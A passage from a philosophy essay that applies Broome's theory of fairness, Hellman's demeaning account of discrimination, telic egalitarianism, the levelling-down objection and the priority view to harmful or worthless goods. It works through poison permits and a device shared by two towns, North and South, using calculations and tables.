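An applicant might accept all of this and still say it is unfair for other people to have permits. The economist and philosopher John Broome has a theory of fairness that helps to assess this complaint, and Piller defends it in detail in *Treating Broome Fairly*. There can be many reasons to give someone a good, but Broome calls a reason a claim only when it is a duty owed to that person. Students, for instance, have a claim to proper teaching. Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims require equal satisfaction, and a weaker claim requires less than a stronger one, but still some.

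Suppose a doctor has one indivisible dose of a medicine and two patients with equal claims to it. If either patient gets the dose, the result is unfair to the other. If neither gets it, Broome thinks the doctor has treated them perfectly fairly. Few would recommend withholding the dose, and Broome doesn't have to, because he separates fairness from the general duty to satisfy claims. He thinks the doctor should give one of them the medicine because the benefit is more important than the unfairness.

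Broome explains the appeal of lotteries in the same way. A coin toss gives each patient an equal chance of getting the medicine, but only one of them gets it. Tossing a coin is therefore fairer than picking a patient, but less fair than giving the medicine to nobody. The doctor should toss the coin only if the benefit of using the medicine outweighs the unfairness of the result.

Unequal claims are harder to deal with. Brad Hooker, one of Broome's critics, imagines that one person needs the medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims might give the second person one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not require it. If the claims are nearly equal, say 51 to 49, giving the person with the weaker claim no chance would be seriously unfair, so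 a weighted lottery makes sense. If they are 90 to 10, Piller judges it fairer to satisfy the stronger claim outright, because satisfying the much weaker claim would be worse than denying it a chance.

Nobody owes the residents of the city any poison, so they have no claims to it, and in Broome's sense it is not unfair that only some of them get it. We can't say that people without claims should be treated equally because they have equal claims of zero strength. That would make anyone who gives a present to one stranger unfair to all the others. Wanting or needing something is often not enough for a claim. Piller notes that if he needs an onion for his dinner, very few people owe him one.

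Suppose, though, that the residents did all have equal claims to permits, perhaps because the city had promised them. If the city had fewer permits than applicants, it still should not hold a lottery. The benefit to the winner can justify the unequal result of a lottery for medicine, but a worthless poison benefits nobody, so refusing everybody would be fairer and no worse for anyone.

Many people find it hard to accept that giving nobody anything can be perfectly fair. Hooker asks whether someone who owes money to two people treats them fairly by burning it. Broome's theory implies that the debtor does treat them fairly, but wrongs them by not paying what is owed. Whether or not that answer is convincing, Hooker's objection does not apply to the poison, because in the original case the city owes nobody a permit.

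Equal treatment can also be terrible. Piller tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 student protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, since everyone got beaten. If the city gave everyone poison and everyone suffered equally, that would be fair in the same limited sense.

Applicants may still have claims to something other than the poison. A public office owes them a decision under rules that it can justify to all of them. In another of Piller's examples, a lecturer marks essays by rolling dice but marks one student's essay properly. If the mark is poor, that student can complain about not getting the dice, although nobody has a right to have their work marked that way. The example doesn't match the poison case perfectly, because the dice might have given the student a better mark.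 But it suggests that people can object to being singled out even when nobody should have been given what the others got.

### Exclusion that demeans

According to Hellman (2020), the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks that discrimination can wrong people by unfairly subordinating them, infringing freedoms of decision that they are entitled to, or denying them access to basic goods. The third wrong does not apply to poison, because poison is not a basic good. The freedoms include deciding how to live without having to worry about how others treat one's race or sex. A rule about poison permits could interfere with this, but only slightly if nobody has reason to want a permit. Whether a refusal subordinates people does not depend on the value of what they are refused.

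In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Deborah Hellman argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them. An action demeans people if it expresses that they are less worthy of concern or respect and whoever performs it has enough power over them to put them down. A passer-by who shouts an insult at a judge expresses contempt but usually lacks the power to demean the judge.

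On this view, a rule can demean people who do not feel humiliated by it. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, discusses Rosa Parks, who refused to move to the back of a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. The city demeaned Parks even though she kept her dignity. Hellman also describes Robben Island prison in South Africa, where Nelson Mandela and other black prisoners had to wear short trousers while white, Indian and mixed-race prisoners could wear long ones. South Africans associated shorts with boys, so the rule treated black men as children. Long trousers are worth having in a cold prison, but the lost warmth was not the main thing wrong with the rule.

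What a rule expresses depends on its context. Hellman contrasts the Montgomery buses with a school bus on which teenagers must sit at the back. Nobody thinks the school bus rule ranks teenagers below younger children, because teenagers like sitting there and society does not otherwise treat them as inferior. Similarly, refusing poison permits to everyone under 18 would not demean teenagers. A nationality rule for access to an AI model would be harder to interpret, because governments may owe their citizens things they do not owe foreigners.

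Some philosophers deny that an exclusion can be wrong when it does no harm. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative. *Harmless Discrimination* tests this view with a series of cases. In one, a teacher gives students undeserved detentions but spares ethnic minorities because she prefers to avoid their company. The minority students escape a punishment, so it is hard to say that she harms them, but she still seems to wrong them. This case is very close to refusing people a harmful good, since the excluded students are better off without what the others get.

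A defender of the harm-based view could say that an affront to someone's dignity harms them even if they never find out. *Harmless Discrimination* replies that this stretches "harm" to cover almost anything that might make an act wrong, which leaves the view with no real rivals. A defender could also say that the teacher has a bad character but does nothing wrong by sparing the students, though this is more plausible for private thoughts than for official decisions. A discriminatory policy can also do harm by encouraging other people to discriminate. If the city's rule makes employers more suspicious of a group, its members can object on the harm-based view too, but the harm comes from the rule rather than from their lack of poison.

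T. M. Scanlon's objection to unequal concern applies to institutions that owe everyone the same benefit but provide it better for some people without a good reason. For example, if a town keeps the roads in one district in good repair and neglects them in another, residents of the neglected district can object even if their roads are still usable. The objection does not apply directly to the permits, because the city does not owe anyone poison. But it does apply to what the city owes everyone who deals with it, such as reading their applications and hearing their appeals. If officials throw away one group's forms unread, they fail in that duty even if the permit is useless.

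Scanlon also suggests, in a passage quoted in *Harmless Discrimination*, that it may be permissible not to give someone a benefit, but impermissible to withhold it because they belong to a racial group one regards as inferior. The same should be true when the thing withheld is not a benefit, because the reason for refusing would be just as insulting.

### One group refused a permit

Now suppose the city gives a permit to any adult who asks, except members of a particular ethnic minority. Nobody has used the poison or threatened to.

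Members of the minority can object that the city has picked them out by ethnicity, even though they have no claim to the poison and are not missing an advantage. They have lost an option, but only Carter, Steiner and others who value freedom regardless of its content would see this as a loss. The reason the city gives will affect how serious the wrong is. If officials think that members of the minority cannot be trusted with dangerous things, the city is publicly declaring them less responsible than everyone else. If clerks simply do not want them at the counter, the case resembles the teacher's detentions. In both cases the city uses the rule to express that they count for less, and it has the power to make this matter, so on Hellman's account the rule demeans them. The rule may also violate Scanlon's requirement of equal concern, if the city refuses to consider their applications on the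 same terms.

The case would be different if the poison gave off a vapour that was dangerous only to people with an inherited condition common in the minority. Refusing permits to people with the condition might be overprotective, but it would not imply that they were inferior. The city could test applicants individually, and if it still excluded the whole minority, it would be fair to ask why.

The city can end the discrimination by offering permits to the minority or by abolishing them for everyone. Either way, it stops using ethnicity to decide who may have the poison. Abolishing the permits deprives nobody of anything that would make their life go better, whereas closing all the city's schools to avoid admitting minority children would deprive every child of an education. Extending the permits may put more people in danger, including members of the minority. So the minority's complaint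 supports a demand for equal treatment, but it does not favour extending the permits over abolishing them.

Someone who agrees with Carter would say that abolition leaves everyone slightly less free, which is a reason to extend the permits instead. But that reason applies to all the residents and has nothing to do with the discrimination. It also has to be weighed against the risk of poisoning.

A more serious worry is that abolition can itself be an insult. If the mayor announces that it would be better for nobody to have a permit than for "those people" to have one, the city has replaced one demeaning act with another. Extending the permits with a similar sneer would be no better. Whichever remedy it chooses, the city should say that the old rule was wrong, and it may owe the minority an apology, since neither remedy undoes the years the rule was in force.

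Abolition also has to be complete. If the city stops issuing permits but lets existing holders keep theirs, the only people with poison will be those whom the old rule favoured. The city could solve this by cancelling the old permits and collecting the bottles, but it may be unable to recover any that holders have hidden. In that case, the minority will still have less access to poison than everyone else, even though the city no longer treats them as inferior. Offering the minority permits would make access more equal, but only by adding more poison to the city.

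## Checking whether the inequality is bad in itself

A city can treat every permit applicant properly and still end up with only some residents having poison, perhaps because only half of them applied. A resident without poison might still object that inequality is bad in itself, regardless of who produced it. This objection doesn't depend on the inequality's effects, such as the power it can give some people over others.

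### What telic egalitarians object to

Parfit devised a thought experiment to isolate the telic view, on which inequality is bad in itself. Suppose nobody has crossed the Atlantic yet, and neither half of the world's population knows that the other half exists. In one version of this world, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In another, everyone is at 145. The unequal world has the higher average, and its inequality cannot cause envy or conflict, because the two halves never meet. Someone who still thinks the unequal world is worse because of its inequality must think that inequality is bad in itself. (Someone who holds the priority view could prefer the equal world for another reason, because gains matter more when they go to people who are badly off.)

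Telic egalitarians do not have to object to every inequality. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, treats equality as a part of fairness, and holds that it is bad when some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He does not object to there being more roaches than whales, to people differing in hair colour, or to inequalities that people deserve. In one example, John is much worse off than Judy. If John is suffering the consequences of ignoring his own better judgment, Temkin feels compassion for him but does not think his situation is unfair. If John is worse off because a branch fell on him during a walk, Temkin also thinks his situation is unfair.

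The same distinction applies to harmful goods. Someone who knowingly drinks a poisonous tonic and falls ill is like the John who chose badly, while someone who falls ill because a neighbour spilled tonic into the well is like the John under the tree. It is harder to say which of the two an addicted smoker is like.

Lacking a poison that has no use seems neither good nor bad in itself, much like having brown hair. In *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (2020), Gustafsson reports that Raz finds it implausible that distributing something equally has intrinsic value when the thing itself is intrinsically neither good nor bad. If Raz is right, equality cannot be the only thing with intrinsic value, because whatever people have equal amounts of must matter too. *Equality and Value-holism* (2007) similarly restricts egalitarianism to the belief that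 equality in the distribution of "significant goods" is intrinsically valuable.

Raz's point applies to money as much as to poison, since money is not good in itself either. But people with more money are usually better off, so an unequal distribution of money is a fair sign that some people's lives are going worse than others'. We cannot infer this from an unequal distribution of poison until we know who gets hurt.

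However, an injury makes someone's life go worse, and telic egalitarians compare how well people's lives go. So they can be indifferent to unequal access and still object to unequal harm. They have no complaint about inequality in the valley with a single furnace, because the fumes harm everyone equally. They would object to the inequality if every household had a furnace but only people with weak lungs were injured.

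Unequal access to a harmful good can make people more equal. Suppose only the town of North can buy a tonic that harms whoever drinks it. Drinking it lowers North's well-being from 10 to 8, while the town of South stays at 6, so the gap between them falls from 4 to 2. A telic egalitarian must regard this as an improvement in one respect, although some people are worse off and nobody is better off.

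### The levelling-down objection

Many philosophers find that implication hard to believe. Parfit imagines a natural disaster that makes the better off as badly off as everyone else. He also imagines destroying sighted people's eyes just to make everyone blind, with no benefit to those who are already blind. Both changes remove an inequality, so if inequality is bad in itself, both must be good in one way. The levelling-down objection is that they are not good in any way.

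The objection concerns destroying sighted people's eyes, which does nothing for the blind, rather than taking things from some people to help others. Parfit asks us to suppose that, after some genetic change, all children are born as twins, one of each pair is blind, and surgeons transplant one eye from each sighted baby to its twin. Some people would say that this violates the sighted twin's rights. Parfit is inclined to think it justified, and he points out that it would be much better for the children who would otherwise be blind.

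Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they do not think inequality is bad in itself. They can say that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. But then they have no complaint about inequality between two halves of the world whose people have never met, since nobody caused it.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, keeps the telic view and accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He does not think we should blind anybody, because he is a pluralist who thinks several things matter besides equality. "Equality is not all that matters," he writes. "But it matters some." He adds that other ideals also have terrible implications if we pursue nothing else. The principle of utility, for example, would require us to torture an innocent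 person if enough other people each gained a tiny amount, but we do not conclude that people's well-being is worthless.

Shlomi Segall also defends the telic view. He argues that undeserved inequalities are bad in themselves, not just because some people are poor or badly off.

Pluralists can disagree about how much equality matters. Parfit's Strong Egalitarians think that an increase in inequality can make things worse overall even if it benefits some people and harms nobody. Moderates think such an increase makes things worse in one respect, but that the benefits always outweigh this. Parfit denies that the moderate position is trivial. In the first of three possible outcomes, everyone is at 100; in the second, half are at 100 and half at 200; in the third, half are at 70 and half at 200. A moderate must prefer the second to the first, but may think the third is worse than the first, although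 its total well-being is much larger.

This leaves the problem of how to weigh equality against well-being. Mack (2023), in *Two Demands upon Luck Egalitarians*, objects that egalitarians who appeal to several values must explain how those values combine to rank outcomes. The demand is reasonable, though it applies to nearly everyone who thinks more than one thing matters. Parfit suspects that the relative importance of equality and well-being may be imprecise even in principle.

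### Whether something can be bad but bad for nobody

Temkin thinks the levelling-down objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan. It holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one in any respect, and likewise for "better". People seldom state the Slogan outright, but they rely on it when they ask how an inequality could be bad if it is worse for no one. Temkin thinks it also lies behind economists' belief that it is irrational not to make some people better off when nobody would lose by it.

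His first counterexample is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. One generation can choose between two policies. Under "live for today", they have children immediately and use up natural resources. Under "take care of tomorrow", they save resources and have children a few years later. The parents are slightly better off if they live for today, but their children are worse off than the later children would have been. However, the later children would be different people. The children born under "live for today" would never have existed under the other policy, so they cannot say that it would have been better for them. Nobody is worse off because their parents lived for today, yet most people think "live for today" is the worse policy.

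A defender of the Slogan could restrict it to choices that do not affect who exists, which would still cover North and South. So Temkin gives a second counterexample, about an afterlife in which saints do better than sinners, as they deserve. Suppose we improve the sinners' lives until they are better off than the saints, whose lives stay the same. This is worse for nobody, but many people think something is bad about mass murderers doing better than saints.

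John Broome replies that it is bad for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin doubts this. The saints might be in a separate heaven and never find out, or they might be saintly enough to be pleased for the sinners. In another version of the case there are no saints, only sinners who live better than even saints would deserve. If that is unjust, it can hardly be because it is bad for the sinners. Broome agrees that it is not bad for them but denies that it is unjust, because he thinks retributive justice only determines how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin thinks it also determines how they should fare in absolute terms. Most people believe, for example, that it is unjust to punish the innocent, even if the guilty are punished more.

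A defender of the Slogan can also take a broader view of what is good for people. If suffering an injustice makes your life worse even when you never notice it, the saints are worse off after all. But an egalitarian can then say that being worse off than others is also bad for you even when you never notice it, so the Slogan is no longer an argument against equality.

These arguments are persuasive against the Slogan, but it is less clear how much they support the view that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit finds the principle that nothing can be bad if it is bad for nobody less plausible than the levelling-down objection, and thinks it cannot strengthen the objection. Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, also argues that the objection is best understood as resting on something other than this principle. The saints and sinners case shows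 that something can be bad without being bad for anyone, but it does not show that inequality is bad in this way. Someone who sees nothing good about blinding the sighted may still see nothing good about it after giving up the Slogan. Temkin rightly answers that such people are only repeating their denial, not arguing for it, but this leaves each side with its own intuition.

Temkin's best attempt to shift that intuition is a story in which some people find rare berries that make them immortal, while everyone else still has to die. A child who is afraid of death asks why she must die when Katie doesn't have to, and says it isn't fair. Temkin thinks she is right, even though the berries don't harm her. He is not sure it would be worse overall for a few people to have the berries than for nobody to have them, but he is glad he doesn't face the choice.

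Many people will agree with the child, but whether her complaint is justified depends on what the berries do. If they did Katie no good, it would be odd to call it unfair that only she had eaten them. If they also made her breath poisonous to other children, those children could object to being poisoned, but they would have no reason to want berries of their own unless the berries also protected them from her breath.

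### Equality that has to help someone

Some egalitarians have tried to describe the value of equality so that levelling down never counts as an improvement. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen do this by distinguishing two conceptions of equality. Under a purely structural conception, all that matters is whether people's shares are the same. Under their own common good conception, it is also better for everyone to be better off than for everyone to be worse off. To find the ideal distribution for any set of circumstances, they take the arrangement with the highest average welfare and imagine all the good in it divided equally. They judge how unjust an actual distribution is partly by its distance from this ideal, which they measure so that a distribution that is better than another for some people and worse for nobody is also less unjust.

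In the example of North and South, universal denial has the highest average, with North at 10 and South at 6, so the ideal is for everyone to be at 8. If we add up each town's distance from 8 in either direction, the total in Case 1 is 4 under both universal denial (2 for each town) and universal access (0 for North and 4 for South). Christiano and Braynen cannot want this tie, since everyone is worse off under universal access. Counting only how far each town falls below 8 works better here. The distance is then 2 under universal denial, and under universal access it is 4 in Case 1 and 2.5 in Case 2.

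When a good with no positive value harms someone, denying it to everyone is better for that person and worse for nobody. The common good conception must therefore count universal denial as less unjust overall, whatever the details of the measure.

A critic might say that Christiano and Braynen have merely combined two values, equality and welfare, under one name. A pluralist can also prefer universal denial, and can say which of the two values explains that preference. But unlike Christiano and Braynen, pluralists have to admit that levelling down is good in one way.

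On Andrew Mason's view, conditional egalitarianism, equality is valuable in itself, but only when it benefits at least one person. Blinding the sighted benefits no one, so the equality it produces has no value. One of Holtug's two objections in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007) is that the view violates transitivity, the rule that when one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third.

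For example, Ann is at 10 and Bob is at 5. If Ann falls to 4 and Bob rises to 6, the gap shrinks from 5 to 2 and Bob benefits, so the change is an improvement with respect to equality. If Ann then rises to 5 and Bob falls to 5, the gap disappears and Ann benefits, so this is an improvement too. By transitivity, both being at 5 should be better with respect to equality than Ann being at 10 and Bob at 5. But in a direct comparison, Ann has lost 5 and nobody has gained anything, so the conditional egalitarian has to deny that both being at 5 is better in this respect.

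Holtug also objects that there is no plausible explanation of why equality should have to benefit someone before it has value of its own. Temkin mentions a possible answer in a footnote, drawing on work by Shelly Kagan and Frances Kamm. A feature can matter in some settings and not in others, so perhaps universal blindness cancels the value of equality instead of outweighing it. This explains how equality's value could depend on a condition, but not why the condition should be that equality benefits someone.

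Despite these problems, conditional egalitarianism gives sensible answers about the device. Taking it from North narrows the gap and helps South, so the gain in equality counts. In Case 2, which starts from universal denial, giving the device to both towns also narrows the gap but helps nobody, so that gain does not count.

### Adding up the inequality

To weigh inequality against well-being, we need a way to measure inequality. Temkin has suggested that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another through no fault of their own, it is worse for two people to be in that position, and that being worse off than two people is worse than being worse off than one. Gustafsson states this as the Additive Individual-Complaints Measure, which adds up the differences in well-being between every pair of people, leaving out those that are the worse-off person's own fault.

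He then applies it to a population of n people, with one person at 2 and the other n − 1 at 1. The person at 2 forms an unequal pair with each of the others, with a difference of 1 in each pair, so the total inequality is n − 1. If that person fell to 1, the inequality would be zero. This is a case of levelling down, since one person would lose a unit and nobody would gain.

To avoid saying that this would be better overall, an egalitarian has to limit how much inequality counts. If each unit of inequality counts k times as much as a unit of well-being, then k(n − 1) must be less than 1, where n is the number of people. With 11 people, k must be less than a tenth, and with 1,001 people, less than a thousandth. Since the population can be as large as we like, Gustafsson concludes that on this measure inequality must have no weight, or almost none, compared with well-being.

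Parfit's defence of moderate egalitarians relies partly on the claim that a change that harms nobody cannot greatly increase inequality unless it also greatly benefits some people. This claim is false on the additive measure, where a small benefit to one person can increase inequality without limit.

Two possible repairs do not help. Temkin has proposed capping how much inequality can count against other ideals, but Gustafsson replies that inequality would still have almost no weight in large populations. Gustaf Arrhenius has proposed that relations of equality between people are good and relations of inequality are bad. His proposal makes the problem worse, because levelling down would both remove n − 1 unequal pairs and create n − 1 equal ones.

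Temkin himself noticed that the additive measure gives strange results when populations differ in size. In a world with 10 people at a high level and 10 people 90 units below them, there are 100 unequal pairs, and the gaps add up to 9,000. In a second world with 1,000 people in each group and a gap of only 0.01, there are a million unequal pairs, and the gaps add up to 10,000. The measure therefore ranks the second world as more unequal.

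Other measures avoid Gustafsson's conclusion. One is the average difference between pairs of people, rather than the total. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. It is the sum of the differences between people, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n²µ, where n is the number of people and µ is the average level. The table shows all three measures for Gustafsson's case.

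| Number of people | Total of the differences | Average difference | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

As the population grows, the total rises while the average difference and the Gini coefficient fall towards zero. On either of the latter two measures, an egalitarian has no pressing reason to make one lucky person among a thousand worse off. But Gustafsson points out that an egalitarian who uses them must give up the simple idea that attracted Temkin, that every additional person with a complaint makes things worse by the size of that complaint.

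### The gaps between North and South

Both towns have the same number of people, so the additive total is always the gap between them multiplied by a constant, and ranking the arrangements by either measure gives the same order.

| Arrangement | North | South | Gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal denial (both cases) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Case 1, one-sided access | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.167 |
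| Case 1, universal access | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.167 |
| Case 2, one-sided access | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.269 |
| Case 2, universal access | 9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.121 |

A telic egalitarian already objects to the gap of 4 under universal denial, which the device does not cause. When only North has the device, the gap grows by 1 in Case 1 and by 3 in Case 2. On telic grounds, South can object to the unequal access only because of this increase.

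In Case 1, giving South the device brings the gap back to 4. Judged by the gap alone, universal access is exactly as good as universal denial, although everyone is 2 units worse off. Telic egalitarians need their other values to distinguish the two options. By the Gini coefficient, universal access is instead as unequal as one-sided access, because a gap of 4 is proportionally larger when people have less. Temkin would not accept that reasoning. He holds that inequality is worse in a world where some people are at 2,000 and others at 1,000 than in one where some are at 20 and others at 10, though the Gini coefficient would be the same if the groups were the same size.

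In Case 2, universal access is the most equal arrangement available, whether measured by the gap or by the Gini coefficient. Judged on equality alone, it is therefore better than universal denial. But both towns are worse off than when nobody has the device. Giving it to both would be levelling down, and a telic egalitarian has to say that there is something good about doing so.

Moderates would say that this is outweighed, but Strong Egalitarians might not. If they use the additive measure, even a very small weight on inequality can favor universal access. If each town has n people, universal access lowers total well-being by 1.5n and total inequality by 0.5n² compared with universal denial. It is therefore better overall if k, the weight of a unit of inequality relative to a unit of well-being, is greater than 3/n. With 1,000 people in each town, anyone whose k is above 0.003 would have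 to give both towns the device. If we use averages for both well-being and inequality, k must be above about 3 however large the towns are, so an egalitarian could care a good deal about inequality and still prefer that nobody had the device.

### Taking away something worthless

Gustafsson's argument concerns a person who really is better off than everyone else. He does not apply it to goods with no positive value, so what follows extends his argument.

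Suppose that the one lucky person in his case has a useless device instead of an extra unit of well-being. If the device does nothing, everybody has a well-being of 1 whether or not the holder keeps it. The holder has access that the other n − 1 people lack, but there are no differences in well-being to add up, so the inequality is zero. Confiscating the device would neither level anybody down nor make people more equal in the way that telic egalitarians care about.

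Now suppose that the device harms everyone except its holder. The holder stays at 1 and the others fall to 0.5. The additive measure gives a total inequality of 0.5(n − 1), which again grows without limit as the population does. But this time, taking the device away removes the inequality by raising everyone else to 1, and the holder loses nothing. This improves both equality and well-being, so we do not have to limit the weight of either to reach the right answer. Gustafsson's limit on the importance of inequality comes from cases in which the two conflict.

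The point holds for any good with no positive value, because denying such a good to everyone makes nobody worse off. In both cases, taking the device from North leaves North at 10, raises South to 6 and narrows the gap to 4, so people in North would be mistaken to call this levelling down.

The owners may have other objections. Officials might have to search their homes to find the devices, and the searches could leave them worse off even if losing the devices does not. They may believe they are entitled to keep what they own, whether or not it does them any good. And if owning a device makes their lives better, it is not worthless, and taking it away is an ordinary case of making some people worse off to protect others.

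The guarantee that nobody loses also depends on removing the good completely. If both towns have the device in Case 2 and only North gives it up, North can no longer deter South and may end up much worse off.

Even complete removal can make people less equal. If both towns have the device in Case 2 and both give it up, everyone gains, but the gap widens from 3.5 to 4. Temkin discusses an objection that applies to such cases, the raising-up objection, which mirrors the levelling-down objection. According to it, merely improving some people's lives does not make things worse in any respect. A telic egalitarian must reject this and hold that disarming both towns is slightly regrettable. So although the levelling-down objection gives North no reason to keep a worthless device, the telic view still has a problem when spreading the device, or keeping it in both towns, would make people more equal.

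A telic egalitarian who regrets the wider gap does not need the device to narrow it. If North could give up one unit of well-being per person so that each person in South gained one, North would be at 9 and South at 7. That gap of 2 is smaller than any the device could produce in either case, and nobody would have to be injured.

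## Weighing the harm by how badly off people are

South's losses can matter more than North's even if the gap between the towns does not matter. On the priority view, South's fall from 6 to 5 is worse than North's fall from 10 to 9, and South's fall would be just as bad if North did not exist.

### Adding up weighted well-being

The value of an arrangement A on this view is

V(A) = g(w(1, A)) + g(w(2, A)) + … + g(w(n, A)),

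where w(i, A) is again the well-being of person i, and g is an increasing, concave function. Increasing means that every benefit adds something, and concave means that each further unit adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example. A person who rises from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, but someone already at 1 has to rise to 4 to add another 1, and someone at 4 has to rise to 9. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, calls what this adds up a "sum of weighted benefits".

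The priority view leaves open how steeply the weights should fall as people become better off. Thomas Nagel imagined a family with one healthy child and one who suffers from a painful handicap. They can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, though he did not think this urgency was necessarily decisive. Parfit puts the children's levels of wellbeing at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. If we add the square roots of these levels, the suburb scores higher, by 8.00 to 7.63. To favour the city, we need a function about as steep as −1/w, where w is wellbeing, which gives −0.150 for the city and −0.151 for the suburb. So two people who hold the priority view can disagree about where the family should live.

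They can also disagree about what it means to be badly off. Parfit distinguishes giving priority to people whose lives as a whole go worse from giving priority to people who are worse off at the time. Suppose a rich northerner with a long and happy life behind her is in agony after an attack with the device. On the whole-life version, relieving her pain has less priority than an equal benefit to a southerner whose life has been poor throughout. On the at-the-time version, relieving her pain takes priority while the agony lasts. Some people combine the two. The figures for North and South describe how whole lives go, so the calculations below use the whole-life version.

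If each person is equally well off under two arrangements, the formula gives both the same value, even if different people have access to the device. On this view, a resident therefore has no complaint about being refused a useless poison, but does have one about being poisoned, and it is stronger if they were already badly off. How people came to be badly off also makes no difference to the value. The illness of someone who knowingly drank a harmful tonic counts as much as that of a neighbour whose well the tonic polluted, and anyone who thinks the drinker's illness should count for less needs a further principle.

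### North and South again

The towns have equal populations, so one person can represent each.

| Arrangement | Square root of North's level | Square root of South's level | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal denial (both cases) | 3.16 | 2.45 | 5.61 |
| Case 1, one-sided access | 3.16 | 2.24 | 5.40 |
| Case 1, universal access | 2.83 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| Case 2, one-sided access | 3.16 | 1.73 | 4.89 |
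| Case 2, universal access | 3.00 | 2.35 | 5.35 |

Universal denial ranks first in both cases. It would rank first under any increasing function, because no other arrangement makes anyone better off when a good has no positive value. The priority view therefore never favours levelling both towns down, whereas comparing only the gaps did in Case 2.

One-sided access ranks above universal access in Case 1, where misuse dominates, and below it in Case 2, where South needs the device as a deterrent. This reversal does not depend on the square root either. In Case 1, both towns are better off when only North has the device than when both have it. In Case 2, giving the device to South raises both the total and the level of the worse-off town, so any function that gives priority to the worse off will rank universal access higher.

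### When denial is no longer possible

Suppose North already has the device and nobody can take it away. The only choice left is whether South should have it too, and nobody knows whether misuse or deterrence will have the larger effect. Let p be the probability of Case 2.

If Case 1 turns out to be true, giving South the device changes the sum of square roots by 4.83 − 5.40 = −0.57. If Case 2 is true, it changes the sum by 5.35 − 4.89, which is 0.45 before rounding. The expected change is

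0.45p − 0.57(1 − p),

and this is positive when p is greater than 0.57 ÷ (0.57 + 0.45), or about 0.56.

Someone who simply adds up well-being would need a higher probability p of Case 2 to favor universal access. Universal access lowers the total from 15 to 12 in Case 1 and raises it from 13 to 14.5 in Case 2. The expected change is 1.5p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two thirds.

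Giving priority to the worse off makes universal access easier to justify because of who gains and who loses. In Case 1, universal access takes away three units, two of them from North, which is well off. In Case 2, North loses one unit and South gains two and a half, starting from 3, the lowest level in the example. If we take the square root of each level, each unit North loses in Case 1 counts for about 0.17, and each unit South gains in Case 2 counts for about 0.25.

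The choice of function has a large effect on the result:

| Function g(w) | Weight of a small benefit at 3, compared with one at 10 | South should have the device if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 1 | 0.67 |
| √w | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| log w | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| −1/w | 11.1 | 0.35 |

If p is 0.5, someone who uses the square root would keep the device from South, while someone who uses the logarithm would give it to South. They agree on all the facts, and both give priority to the worse off. There is no obvious way to settle their disagreement, but they can make it precise by each saying how much North should give up to help South by one unit.

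Absolute levels matter too. If everyone in both towns were 10 units better off throughout and the device did the same damage, the gaps between the towns would be unchanged, but the bar with the square root would rise to 0.62. This is because South would no longer be so badly off, so its losses would deserve less extra weight.

The priority view does not always favour spreading a harmful good to those who lack it. Suppose instead that in Case 1 universal access did not harm North but lowered South to 1, perhaps because only southerners misused the device, and only against each other. Simple addition would then set the bar at 0.73. The square root would hardly change this, and the logarithm would raise it to 0.76, since the people who would lose most would also be the worst off.

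Neither town would choose any of these thresholds. South's expected level is 5 − 2p without the device and 4 + 1.5p with it, so South does better with the device whenever p is above 0.29. North would never want South to have it. For a real technology, much depends on evidence about whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers, and each side has an interest in interpreting that evidence in its own favor.

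### Prospects and outcomes

These calculations are ex post, meaning that they apply the function to each way things might turn out and then average the results. An ex ante calculation averages each person's possible levels first and then applies the function to the average. With one-sided access, North is certain to be at 10 and South's expected level is 5 − 2p. With universal access, North's expected level is 8 + p and South's is 4 + 1.5p. The two are equally good when

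√(8 + p) + √(4 + 1.5p) = √10 + √(5 − 2p),

which gives a p of about 0.57.

The bar rises slightly, from 0.56, because averaging South's possible levels of 5 and 3 under one-sided access hides the possibility that South ends up at 3. Steeper functions give that possibility more weight, so the gap between the two methods' results widens. The ex ante bar is 0.49 with the logarithm and 0.39 with −1/w, compared with 0.47 and 0.35 ex post.

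In other cases the two methods give different results. Parfit imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted. One is at 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be the one at 10. We can either raise the person at 10 to 20 or raise the person at 80 to 91. Ex ante, the second act is better for both men, since it gives each an even chance of gaining 11 rather than 10. Ex post, the first act is better, because it helps whoever is badly off, and the square roots of the two men's levels add up to 13.4 rather than 12.7.

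Parfit defends the first act, even though it gives both men worse prospects. He credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with first noticing that priority can conflict with the principle that we should do what is expectably better for everyone. Parfit thinks this principle's appeal comes from the claim that we should not do what is actually worse for everyone. We know that the second act would actually be worse for one of the men, the one who would be at 10. Parfit's argument is convincing here, because not knowing which man this is gives us little reason to leave him there.

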